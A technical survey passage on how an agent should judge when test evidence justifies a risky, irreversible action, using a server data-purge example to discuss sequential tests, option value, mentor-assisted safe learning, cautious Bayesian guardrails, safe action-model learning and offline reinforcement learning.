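Repeating the old run gives no information because all three explanations predict the same result. The best test changes both conditions at once. If the data survive, only the "safe everywhere" explanation remains. If the data disappear, the agent won't know which condition was responsible, although it can assign an 80% probability to the configuration.

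Expected information gain is a good guide to choosing tests only when the rival explanations call for different actions. After the last result above, for example, a follow-up test with the production configuration and a half-empty disk would yield 0.72 bits, more than any test in the table. That test is worth something if the agent could correct the configuration and then run the purge, but it is worth nothing if the agent will sort the files by hand whichever condition was to blame.

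### When to stop testing

Running all 17 planned tests is wasteful if an early failure is enough to decide. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that checks the evidence after every observation. The agent chooses two failure rates to distinguish, for example 0.1% and 10%, and keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its results under the higher rate divided by their probability under the lower one. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.999, or about 0.90, and each failure multiplies it by 100.

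If the agent tolerates a 1% chance of error in either direction, it stops testing and accepts the higher rate once the ratio reaches 99, or the lower rate once the ratio falls to 1/99. Starting from a ratio of 1, it needs 45 successes in a row to accept the lower rate. A failure on the first run ends the test because it raises the ratio to 100. A single later failure doesn't end the test, but it raises the total number of successes needed to accept the lower rate from 45 to 89.

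A fixed plan with the same error limits takes 64 runs and accepts the command if no more than one fails. If the command's true failure rate is one in a thousand, the sequential test usually stops after 45 runs. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two failure rates is true. Wald also showed that if the lower failure rate is true, the ratio has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99. The agent can therefore check the results after every run without raising its risk of a false alarm above that limit.

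The theorem applies only to the two failure rates the agent named. A command that fails 2% of the time has a 40% chance of passing 45 runs in a row, and each use of it in production would lose ten hours on average. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1% takes 508 straight successes instead of 45. The 1% error limits are also a convention until the agent relates them to the stakes, though in this case they happen to fit. An agent that began with even odds on failure rates of 0.1% and 10% would put the chance of failure at 0.19% after 45 successes, just under the break-even rate for the purge.

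### Acts that cannot be undone

An agent that sorts the files by hand today can still run the purge tomorrow, but it can't undo a purge that has destroyed the data. Economists studied this difference in decisions about clearing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that if people will later learn more about the benefits of preserving the land, the chance to use that knowledge is itself a benefit of not developing it yet. They called this benefit quasi-option value.

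OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the benefit of waiting to learn more with a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. If it does, preserving it yields 320, compared with 140 for waiting and then converting it to farmland. If it doesn't, preserving it yields 60, and converting it later still yields 140. Someone who waits to find out can therefore preserve the forest in the first case and get 320, or convert it in the second and get 140. Conventional cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of being able to choose later, because it compares only the average value of developing now with the average value of preserving forever.

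Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the option value as E[max] − max[E]. The first term is the average payoff from making the best choice after learning the truth, and the second is the best average payoff available without learning it. The first is never smaller than the second. He also shows that this option value matches the value investment theorists assign to postponing a factory, and that both are a value of information that exists only while the decision remains open.

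Suppose the loss from a failed purge in a server example falls to 100 hours. With the 90% prior and three clean runs, purging now is worth 0.45 hours on average, which is better than never purging. But if the developers will confirm tomorrow whether the command is always safe, waiting is worth 0.97 hours on average, because there is a 97.3% chance that they will say yes and the agent will purge. The option value of waiting is the difference, 0.52 hours. The agent should wait if it would lose less than that from a day with a nearly full disk, and otherwise purge now.

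Arrow and Fisher, as quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), held that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an act, which someone must then weigh against its costs as usual, so an irreversible act can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann add that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for waiting if the information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land. It strengthens the case for some development if only development can produce the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether a field holds oil. They believe the first situation is often more relevant to environmental damage, because biologists can study a forest without felling it.

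A copy of the production server serves the same purpose as the biologists. If no copy is possible, the agent has to learn from the act itself, on as small a scale as will be informative. It might purge one expendable directory, or one server out of fifty. What the agent learns by acting can be enough to make acting worthwhile. With the full 500 hours at stake, a single untested purge loses 1.7 hours on average, but a series of up to ten, ending at the first failure, gains an average of 0.2 hours, because each success gives the agent more reason to expect later purges to be safe. The series is still a poor choice compared with one that starts with 17 quick tests.

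Reversibility is hard to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could reverse it if they tried. For the purge, it depends mostly on how hard it would be to restore the data, so having a backup changes the decision a lot.

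An agent's records also have to distinguish permanent harm from a bad average. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves this for planners whose learned model predicts only the mean result of an action. The proof uses two environments with identical mean predictions. In both, a crossing leads quickly to the goal and a detour takes longer, but in one the crossing sometimes ends in a trap with no way out. A planner that uses only the mean behaves the same way in both, so it either takes a needless detour in the safe environment or risks getting stuck in the other. If an episode lasts 100 steps, the crossing takes 20 and the trap has a 10% chance, the planner's losses in the two environments add up to at least four steps. A note that "the purge frees 40 gigabytes on average" similarly leaves out whether the purge sometimes does permanent harm.

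### Asking someone who knows

A test can be as dangerous as the act itself. If the production server is the only place to try the purge, a trial run risks the same 500 hours as a real one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the problem with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can find out which is which only by choosing, and it can't undo the choice. Any guarantee therefore requires an extra assumption. Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from every error, some assumes prior knowledge of what is safe, and a smaller body of work lets the agent ask for help.

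An agent can benefit from asking someone who is sometimes wrong. Suppose the server agent can ask an administrator who always recognises a safe command but misses one dangerous command in 20. With the 90% prior and 500 hours at stake, the answer is worth 0.84 hours, nearly as much as 17 further tests. The agent should ask if the question takes the administrator five minutes, but an agent with a thousand such questions a day has to decide which ones to ask.

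In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all the steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes the probabilities. It aims to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help in an ever smaller share of steps.

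They also assume "local generalization", which means that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, the same action is almost as safe in a similar one, and the difference in safety is at most proportional to the distance between the situations. Their first theorem shows that even under this assumption, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent never asks about most sections, so it can only guess there, and the small risks accumulate.

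The second theorem is positive, but it requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that a standard learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent mostly follows such an algorithm, but asks the mentor for help when the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking approach zero. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, in environments that never reset.

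The guarantee can be very slow to take effect. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions over *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions when *n* is 1 and about 720,000 when *n* is 10. Describing a server takes more than ten numbers, so its bound would be even higher. These are upper bounds, and an agent might need far fewer questions in practice.

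The more serious objection is that the agent may overlook a difference that matters. If two machines match in every setting it compares but differ in whether their data disks are read-only, it will treat production as familiar and won't ask its mentor. Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent needs only some description of its situation in which nearby cases behave alike, and need not know which description that is. But its detector of unfamiliar situations still has to respond to the facts that matter. The mentor also has to be reliable, and the 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost-safe mentor exists.

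### Cautious Bayesian agents

An agent can also decide when to ask for help by checking whether any plausible model of the world predicts a disaster, instead of measuring similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that selects its models in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It judges each policy by the worst result that any of these models predicts and follows the policy whose worst result is best. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst case of zero reward.

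Their main safety theorem is that if an event in a broad class has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. The proof uses a model that agrees with the truth until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation made before the event can be evidence against this model relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model, so it avoids the event or asks the mentor. In Goodman's terms, "the purge is test-safe" is such a model, and this agent would leave the first production purge to the mentor however many test runs had succeeded.

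The theorem doesn't require a list of disasters in advance, but β may have to be very close to 100%. The bound on the probability of a violation is (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*), where *w* is the prior probability of the true model and *c* is how likely the disaster model is relative to the true model. If *w* is one in a thousand and *c* is one in a hundred, a bound of 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period under the mentor's control could raise *w* greatly before the agent starts acting alone.

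Their agent also assumes that the true model is on its list, and no computer could run it in a complex environment. Its performance results hold only in the limit and don't bound how long it takes to match the mentor. Plaut and colleagues object that those results measure performance only from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already destroyed the database could count as successful if it then did as well as anyone could. Cohen and Hutter's separate theorem about unprecedented events partly answers this objection. They also report that earlier experiments found extreme pessimism, in which a learner always assumes the worst case, more harmful than helpful.

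*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that can veto an agent's actions. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right. A majority vote could overrule that expert, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that expert's. The guardrail therefore considers every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It vetoes an action if the chance of harm under any of these theories exceeds a limit.

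The server agent can treat "always safe" and "sometimes fails" as two theories, with priors of 90% and 10%, and set the limit at the break-even rate of 0.2%. The guardrail then blocks the purge until the posterior of "sometimes fails" is below α. It allows the purge after 11 clean runs if α is 1% and after 111 if α is 0.1%, whereas averaging over the theories allowed it after six. The extra runs provide a guarantee that, if "sometimes fails" is true, an α of 0.1% will keep that theory under consideration permanently with a probability of almost 99%.

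Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that paid more for better choices but exploded, killing the agent, if a single payout exceeded a limit. Profit and safety therefore conflicted. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, it rarely intervened, and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed much like ordinary Bayesian averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to Bayesian averaging when the agent's theories include the true one, as they did here. Bengio and colleagues describe how to limit excess caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as one possible answer.

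### The case against high thresholds

A high threshold can also waste time. If the purge is safe and the disk fills every week, an agent that always declines to run it wastes 52 hours a year. An agent that starts with a uniform prior and tests until it reaches break-even needs 496 more tests, which take almost 50 hours at 0.1 hours each. That much testing could be worthwhile for a command the agent uses weekly, but not for one it will need only twice.

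Declining to purge can also be dangerous. Suppose nobody is available to sort the files. If the agent does nothing, the disk will fill and stop the server, with a loss of 50 hours. A failed purge would lose 500 hours in all. A successful purge is then 50 hours better than doing nothing and a failed one is 450 hours worse, so the break-even failure rate rises to 10%. With three clean runs and the 90% prior, the agent should act. The forum post on option value adds that waiting can mean missing the opportunity altogether, and that waiting is better than acting only if the decision-maker expects to know more later or expects the act to become more valuable.

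Expected value is a weaker guide when the possible loss has no limit. As *L* grows, the break-even rate approaches zero, and an infinite loss would rule out the purge after any finite number of successes. It would also rule out sorting by hand, since a person might delete the wrong directory. If every option carries some chance of an infinite loss, every expected loss is infinite and can't be used to rank the options. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by assuming that rewards lie between zero and one.

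Large finite losses can cause a similar problem. Suppose the purge has a 0.1% chance of losing 500 hours of work, a 0.01% chance of losing 5,000, a 0.001% chance of losing 50,000, and so on. Each step adds half an hour to the expected loss, so the total depends entirely on where the agent stops the list. The expected loss about equals the purge's expected benefit after two steps and exceeds it after three. The agent has almost no evidence about the third step, and three clean runs provide none.

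A company that could not survive losing its database may reasonably refuse a bet that is favourable on average. Decision theorists represent this with a utility function, which can make the loss of 500 hours count for more than 500 times the loss of one hour. Information can then be worth more than the average hours it saves. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against measuring the value of information by the expected increase in utility when attitudes to risk matter. It describes an alternative, the buying price, which is the most the decision-maker should pay for the information.

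Another response is to set a fixed limit on the chance of disaster, as Bengio and colleagues do, and to maximise expected value only among the actions within that limit. This avoids putting a number on the worst loss, but someone still has to choose the limit, and the same limit applies whatever the action would achieve. A limit of 0.2% would block the purge at a 1% chance of failure, whether the purge would save one hour of sorting or keep a hospital's records online.

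## Planning proofs: using an action only where past runs support it

Every threshold so far depends on a number someone must supply, such as a prior, a loss or a tolerable chance of disaster. Planning researchers have a rule that needs none of these. The agent uses an action only when every recorded fact common to all of that action's past successes is also true of the current situation. If the world fits the rule's assumptions, one successful run is enough for the agent to start relying on an action, and the resulting plans never fail.

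Stern and Juba devised the rule in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) for agents that can't risk a failed action or can't replan after one. Their example is a team of tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient's body. Because any experiment might fail, the agent learns only from records of successful plans, such as those carried out under a human operator's control. Each record lists the full state of the world before and after every action.

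### The learning rule

The learner starts with every fact as a condition of every action. For each successful use of an action, it removes the conditions that did not hold, since the action worked without them, and records the facts that changed as effects. The conditions are then the intersection of all the states in which the action succeeded, and the effects are the union of all the changes. These conditions and effects have the same form as the rules that some language-model agents write for themselves.

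Suppose the learner has records of someone opening a door.

| Run | Light | Lock | Weather | Door before and after | Conditions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | On | Unlocked | Rain | Closed, then open | Light on, unlocked, rain, closed |
| Second | On | Unlocked | Dry | Closed, then open | Light on, unlocked, closed |
| Third | Off | Unlocked | Dry | Closed, then open | Unlocked, closed |

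After two runs, the learner still requires the light to be on. The lock affects whether the door opens and the light doesn't, but both conditions have a support of two, and a thousand more openings with the light on would leave their support equal. A single opening in the dark permanently removes the light condition.

Someone else has to provide the run in which the door is opened in the dark, because an agent that follows the learned model opens it only when the light is on. Each of the agent's own successes therefore contains all the conditions already in the model and leaves the intersection unchanged, which is why such successes are excluded from the independent tests.

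### Safety and coverage

Stern and Juba prove that every plan made with the learned model will work in reality, however few runs the learner has seen. An action's real conditions held in every successful run, so the learner has kept them all. It may have missed an effect, such as a light that switches on when the door opens. If the light was already on in the first two runs, the learner recorded no change. But the learned model also requires the light to be on before the door is opened, so the missing effect makes no difference. If the light comes on during the third run, the learner drops that condition and adds the effect in the same step.

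A learner with no records at all would satisfy this safety guarantee by never acting. Stern and Juba therefore prove a separate guarantee about coverage, meaning the share of solvable problems for which the model allows a plan. Let ε be the largest share that the model may miss, and δ the chance that an unlucky sample of runs leaves it missing more. The number of runs *m* is sufficient if

*m* ≥ (2 ln *d* · |*A*| / ε) · (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*| / δ)),

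where |*A*| is the number of actions, |*X*| is the number of variables that describe a state, and *d* is the largest number of values any variable can take. With ten commands, 20 yes-or-no facts, and ε and δ both at 5%, this comes to about 7,900 runs. With 40 facts it comes to about 13,500.

The coverage guarantee depends on who produced the records. If the operator could solve only some of the problems, the guarantee covers only a share of those. Failing to find a plan is also weak evidence that none exists. If 90% of problems have a solution and the model misses 5% of the solvable ones, then 31% of the problems for which it finds no plan are solvable.

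### Rules over types of object

The 2017 learner treats "drive the truck from A to B" and "drive the truck from B to C" as unrelated actions. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) replaces them with one rule for driving any truck between any two locations. The learner can then use a single drive from A to B to learn about every other drive, and the number of runs it needs no longer depends on how many trucks or locations there are.

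Their bound also helps explain why the number of runs grows only linearly. Let *K* be the number of places where a recorded fact could appear in the rules. As a condition, the fact may have to be true, have to be false, or not matter, and there are three similar possibilities for it as an effect, so there are 3^(2*K*) possible models. In a small delivery example, *K* is 6, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, models.

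If a model is so strict that it would block more than 5% of problems, each new run has at least a 5% chance of containing a use that the model forbids, which would make the learner discard it. The chance that the model remains after 324 runs is therefore at most 0.95³²⁴, or about six in 100 million. Multiplying by the number of models gives a chance of at most 3.2% that at least one such model remains. The figure of 324 runs comes from the general formula *m* ≥ (2*K* ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε. Doubling *K* squares the number of models, to 282 billion, but raises the number of runs only to about 587, because each extra run reduces the chance that a model remains by the same factor.

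Juba and colleagues also prove that no other model that is certain to be safe on the same records allows an action in more situations. The guarantee therefore requires the learner's excess caution, and an agent that is to act in more situations needs either more varied runs or an extra assumption.

In practice the learner needed far fewer runs than the bound. On twelve standard planning problems, it recovered the true model from at most two runs, containing between 1 and 72 actions. But the researchers stopped the learning once the model matched the true one, and an agent in the field can't check for that match. The benchmarks are also easy. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* reports that in the standard versions of four such domains, problems after the second added no new kinds of successful example.

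The simplest version of the rule assumes that an action never uses one object in two roles. Suppose a copy command runs with the same folder as source and destination, and the folder ends up locked. The learner can't tell whether the command locks the source, the destination or both. An extended version of the algorithm allows the action only where the result is certain.

### Keeping every model that fits

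Stern and Juba's learner uses only successes, but failures are informative too. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* uses both with a version space, an idea from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A version space is the set of all hypotheses that fit the data. Listing them all would take too long, so the algorithm stores only the strictest and the most permissive ones, which is enough because every hypothesis between them also fits.

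For the door, the strictest hypothesis after two successes is "light on, unlocked, closed", and the most permissive is that the door always opens. Suppose someone then tries the locked door with the light off, and it doesn't open. At least one of "light on" and "unlocked" must be a real condition, so these become the two most permissive hypotheses. When the unlocked door later opens in the dark, "unlocked" is the only most permissive hypothesis left, and the strictest becomes "unlocked, closed". The learner still doesn't know whether the door has to be closed beforehand. Once the strictest and most permissive hypotheses agree, it knows it has the true conditions.

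The strictest hypotheses form a cautious model, the same as Stern and Juba's. Its plans always work, but it rules out many others that would also have worked. The most permissive hypotheses form a model whose plans may fail, but if it allows no plan, no working plan exists. The server agent could follow a plan that the cautious model allows, and give up if even the permissive model allows none. Otherwise, it could look for a safe way to test the conditions on which the two models differ.

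The researchers tested both models on four planning domains, giving the actions extra parameters to make learning harder. The permissive model generally classified new attempts better at first, but the cautious model overtook it as more runs came in.

A version space can also become empty. If an action succeeds in one state and fails in another with the same recorded facts, no hypothesis fits both results, so either an observation was wrong or the true rule is of a kind the learner didn't consider. An empty version space is a useful warning, but it appears only after observations conflict. Three clean purges on read-only disks don't contradict each other, so they would not trigger it.

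### Conditions on numbers

Many conditions concern quantities, such as free disk space, instead of yes-or-no facts. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the cautious rule to conditions that are linear inequalities. Under such conditions, an action that has worked at two points must also work everywhere on the straight line between them. The learner allows the action anywhere in the convex hull of its successes, which is the smallest region that contains them and the straight line between any two points in the region. A purge that worked on disks 40% and 60% full is allowed at 50% but not at 61%.

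The first version of the algorithm needed at least *n* + 1 suitably varied observations of an action involving *n* quantities before using it. The improved version can use an action after one success, but at first only with the values from that success. After a few runs in one simulated travel domain, the improved version solved 75% of the test problems, while the first version solved none.

Mordoch and colleagues compared both versions with PlanMiner, a learner without a safety guarantee. Their learners never produced a plan that failed. PlanMiner's plans contained an impossible action in 75% of test problems in a farming domain and in all of them in a sailing domain. Its farming model was also wrong in 43% of the states where it allowed an action. In a warehouse domain, however, PlanMiner allowed actions in every state where they would work, and only 4% of its plans failed. The safe learners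 allowed actions in at most 36% of those states, even after 70 runs. So caution prevented many failures in farming but few in the warehouse, and an agent wouldn't know in advance which kind of domain it was in.

Some of the learned conditions were plainly accidental. In a domain based on the game Minecraft, the goal was to make a pogo stick, and every run ended once the agent had one. As a result, the learned conditions for every action included not having a pogo stick.

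For numeric conditions, the safety guarantee still holds, but the coverage guarantee may not. Mordoch and colleagues show that no safe learner can guarantee coverage for conditions that compare two quantities, such as a backup that must be no larger than the free space. If the successes lie on a curve, a straight boundary could exclude any unseen point on it while keeping all the observed ones inside, so a safe learner can't allow the action at any point on the curve where it hasn't seen the action succeed.

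The safety proof also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding errors, it holds only if every observed success was far enough inside the true boundary that the errors accumulated over a plan can't cross it. In two domains, there were also too many quantities for the convex-hull software to handle, so the researchers specified the relevant ones for the learner.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proofs assume that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. If the purge has a timing fault, the learner may see three clean runs, treat the command as reliable and lose the data on the fourth. Juba and colleagues say that their rules would be inappropriate in a world that is far from deterministic. If observations also contain errors at unknown rates, they argue, no learner can be sure of finding a safe model, because it can't distinguish a fact that is always present when an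 action succeeds but is sometimes misread from one that is only usually present.

The proofs also assume that the record contains every fact that matters. If it lists the test machines' disks as read-only, the learner keeps "read-only" as a condition and refuses to purge a writable production disk. If the record omits this fact, the learner allows the purge. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the plan's safety depends on the choice of what to log. Recording more facts makes an agent less likely to overlook a condition, but it then needs more runs to rule out irrelevant conditions.

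Other researchers have developed methods that don't require the agent to see every fact. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) describes an algorithm that keeps track of every combination of action model and hidden state that fits what the agent has seen. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) considers an agent that sees only images, and so is uncertain which facts hold and how actions change them. Both methods need a list of the facts that might be hidden, so they wouldn't help an agent whose designers never thought of read-only disks.

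Conditions must also be conjunctions, in which every listed fact has to hold. Suppose a door opens if it is unlocked or if the person has a key. The learner sees one success with an unlocked door and no key, and another with a locked door and a key. Neither "unlocked" nor "has a key" held both times, so it drops both and predicts that a locked door will open for someone without a key. Juba and colleagues can handle such cases by treating "unlocked or has a key" as a single candidate condition. But the number of candidates rises steeply with the number of facts each may combine, and so does the number of runs needed.

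The assumption that future problems resemble past ones matters only for coverage. If the agent learned from quiet weekends and now faces a busy Monday, it may find fewer plans, but those it finds will still work. A software update is more serious because it can change the true rules, which the safety proof assumes never change.

### Choosing experiments under noise

A conditional effect is one that occurs only under certain conditions, and mistaken observations make such effects especially hard to learn. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a robot wiping a plate. A clean sponge cleans the plate, a dirty one makes it dirtier, and a soda can standing on the plate gets knocked off. If the camera once misreads a dirty sponge as clean, a learner that discards every hypothesis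 contradicted by an observation will discard the true one.

Their system, published in August 2026, instead keeps a probability for each hypothesis and lowers it after a wrong prediction. In the robot experiments, each wrong prediction divided a hypothesis's probability by ten, and so did each extra condition it contained. So after "wiping cleans the plate" makes one wrong prediction, it is as likely as "wiping cleans the plate if the sponge is clean", provided the second hypothesis has made none. After two wrong predictions by the first, the second is ten times as likely as the first.

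After the door has opened twice with the light on, Stern and Juba's learner requires the light to be on until it sees the door open with the light off. The new system instead treats "the door always opens" as ten times as likely as "the door opens if the light is on", and adds the condition only if the simpler rule starts to fail.

The system also chooses its own experiments. It predicts the results of four-action sequences under each hypothesis that is still plausible, then takes the first action of the sequence on which the hypotheses disagree most. Each hypothesis predicts one definite result, so the amount of disagreement equals the expected information gain from decision theory.

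Jewett and colleagues tested the system in six simulated domains, with 100 actions for learning and ten harder tasks for evaluation. They compared it with the learner from *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, which extends Stern and Juba's approach. That learner had an advantage because it learned from recordings of a planner that knew the true rules, with some random actions mixed in.

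| Domain | Tasks completed: system that chooses its experiments | Tasks completed: safe learner |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| Miconic (lifts) | 100% | 82% |
| CityCar (road building) | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe (tile puzzle) | 96% | 0% |

Jewett and colleagues attribute the safe learner's results in the larger domains to overly strict conditions, which it learned because 100 actions didn't provide enough data. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Nurikabe the safe learner's model predicted every test transition correctly and still led to no completed tasks. The appendix adds that such models often contained conditions so complex that the planner ran out of time.

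The researchers also corrupted up to 40% of the observed facts at random and allowed 250 actions for learning. As the noise increased, the new system's results declined gradually, while those of the other learners fell sharply. On a real robot arm with about 5% noise, the system completed all 15 evaluation tasks, which involved wiping plates or stacking blocks, some of them magnetic. A model without conditional effects completed 40% of the wiping tasks and 20% of the stacking tasks.

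These tests are small, but they suggest that an agent can learn a useful model from a few hundred well-chosen actions even when some of its observations are wrong. However, the agent gives up the guarantee that its plans will work. It also has to run experiments that may do damage, because disagreement between hypotheses measures only how much the agent would learn from an action. For example, if one hypothesis predicts that a purge will spare the data and another predicts that it will destroy them, the agent has a reason to try the purge.

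The system did worst in CityCar, largely because of an effect that occurs only when the agent destroys a road with a car on it, which rarely happened during its exploration. In a simulator, the agent can observe the effect more often by destroying more roads.

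## Reinforcement learning: visit counts, uncertainty penalties and safe exploration

An agent using the planners' rule can trust an action after one success because it assumes that effects never vary. Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that the same action in the same state can have different effects each time. An agent in that setting has to count its trials and decide how to treat actions it has not yet tried often enough.

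### Optimism until the count is reached

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gives its agent an explicit evidence threshold. The agent treats each action in each state as "unknown" until it has tried that action there *m* times. While an action is unknown, the agent's model assumes that it leads to an imaginary state where every action earns the highest possible reward forever. Once the action is known, the model uses the frequencies the agent has observed. The agent follows whatever plan looks best in this model. If the plan includes unknown actions, the agent gains trials of them. If it includes only known ones, the model's predictions are accurate and the plan is close to the best available.

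The proof sets *m* by working back from the error the agent can tolerate. Small errors about single actions add up over a plan, so each estimate has to be much more precise than the final result. The required *m* is one more than the larger of

(4*NTR*/ε)³ and 6 ln³(6*Nk*²/δ),

where *N* is the number of states, *k* the number of actions, *R* the highest reward and *T* the number of steps a good policy needs to approach its long-run average. The agent may fall short of the best average by about 2ε, and δ is the chance that it does worse. With two states, a *T* of five, an *R* of 1 and an ε of 0.1, the first term is 400³, or 64 million trials of each action in each state. Doubling the number of states multiplies that by eight. Hoeffding's inequality required only 185 trials to estimate a single failure rate to within 0.1. The larger number is enough for the proof to work, but an agent may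 need far fewer.

R-MAX would be dangerous on a production server. The agent has never tried the purge, so its model assumes the purge leads to the best possible future, and the agent runs it. The agent may run the purge again after destroying a database, because the model assumes until the *m*th trial that a purge leads to the imaginary state.

The theorem allows this because Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as its average reward from the worst starting state. If one state is a trap with no way out, no policy's value can exceed what it earns in the trap, so an agent stuck there can still satisfy the theorem. They say their results are mainly interesting where every state can be reached from every other.

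### The same count, added or subtracted

Suppose action A has earned an average reward of 1.0 over 4 trials, and action B has earned 0.8 over 100. The uncertainty in an average shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, which is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. An optimistic agent adds this amount to each average and prefers A, by 1.5 to 0.9. A pessimistic agent subtracts it and prefers B, by 0.7 to 0.5.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, explains when each is appropriate. An optimistic agent that can keep experimenting will correct its mistakes. For example, if every further trial of A earned only 0.6, it would switch to B after 17 more trials. An agent that learns from a fixed record can't correct itself this way, so optimism would lead it to keep picking the actions it knows least about.

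Pessimism has the opposite weakness. If A really is worth 1.0, the pessimistic agent loses 0.2 every time it chooses B, and it never gets the data on A that could change its choice. It would prefer A after 12 trials with the same average, but someone else would have to run the other eight.

The choice between A and B depends on the size of the penalty as well as its direction. If the agent subtracts only half of 1/√*n*, A and B tie at 0.75, and with any smaller penalty it prefers A. The data don't determine how large the penalty should be.

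### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on a fixed record of past runs. Many of its methods first train a model of the environment on the record and then train the policy on runs simulated by the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that training favours actions with a high predicted reward, and so steers the policy towards situations where the model's errors make that prediction too high. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, with selection among millions of simulated runs.

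*MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from each reward the model predicts, so the policy receives *r* − λ*u*, where *r* is the predicted reward, *u* estimates the model's error at that point, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If *u* is a true upper bound on the error, the resulting policy is provably about as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. In practice, *u* was a heuristic estimate rather than a proven bound. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original experiments took it from the random variation that the models predicted, and later researchers tried other estimates.

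MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, blocks unfamiliar states altogether. As *UNIQ* (2026) describes it, MOReL trains several models and applies a huge penalty to any step into a region where their predictions differ too much. The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a plan has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3. With λ at 1, MOPO scores it at 7 and ranks it above a familiar plan worth 6. With an uncertainty limit of 2, MOReL rejects it, even if the predicted reward is raised to 1,000.

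*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) needs no uncertainty penalty because it falls back on the old policy where there is little data. It assumes that the old policy produced the data. If the data contain too few trials of an action in some state, the new policy takes that action in that state exactly as often as the old one did. It can change how often it takes other actions to improve results. For the server agent, the old policy is sorting the files by hand.

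Laroche and colleagues proved that the new policy is unlikely to be much worse than the old one if the required count is high enough. However, with 100 states, four actions and ordinary settings, their formula requires about 100 million trials of each action in each state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightened the proof but still required more than 10 million. Researchers therefore choose the count by experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used 10 because it seemed the best compromise.

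Such small counts worked surprisingly well in simulation. Laroche and colleagues used a grid of 25 squares on which the agent moved in the intended direction 75% of the time. They generated a record, trained a policy on it and measured the policy's performance, and repeated this 100,000 times. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst 1% of runs performed very badly, sometimes even with large records. The old policy had taken some actions so rarely that the record held only one or two trials of them, and the learner based its plans on lucky results. The worst 1% of SPIBB's runs almost always did at least as well as the old policy.

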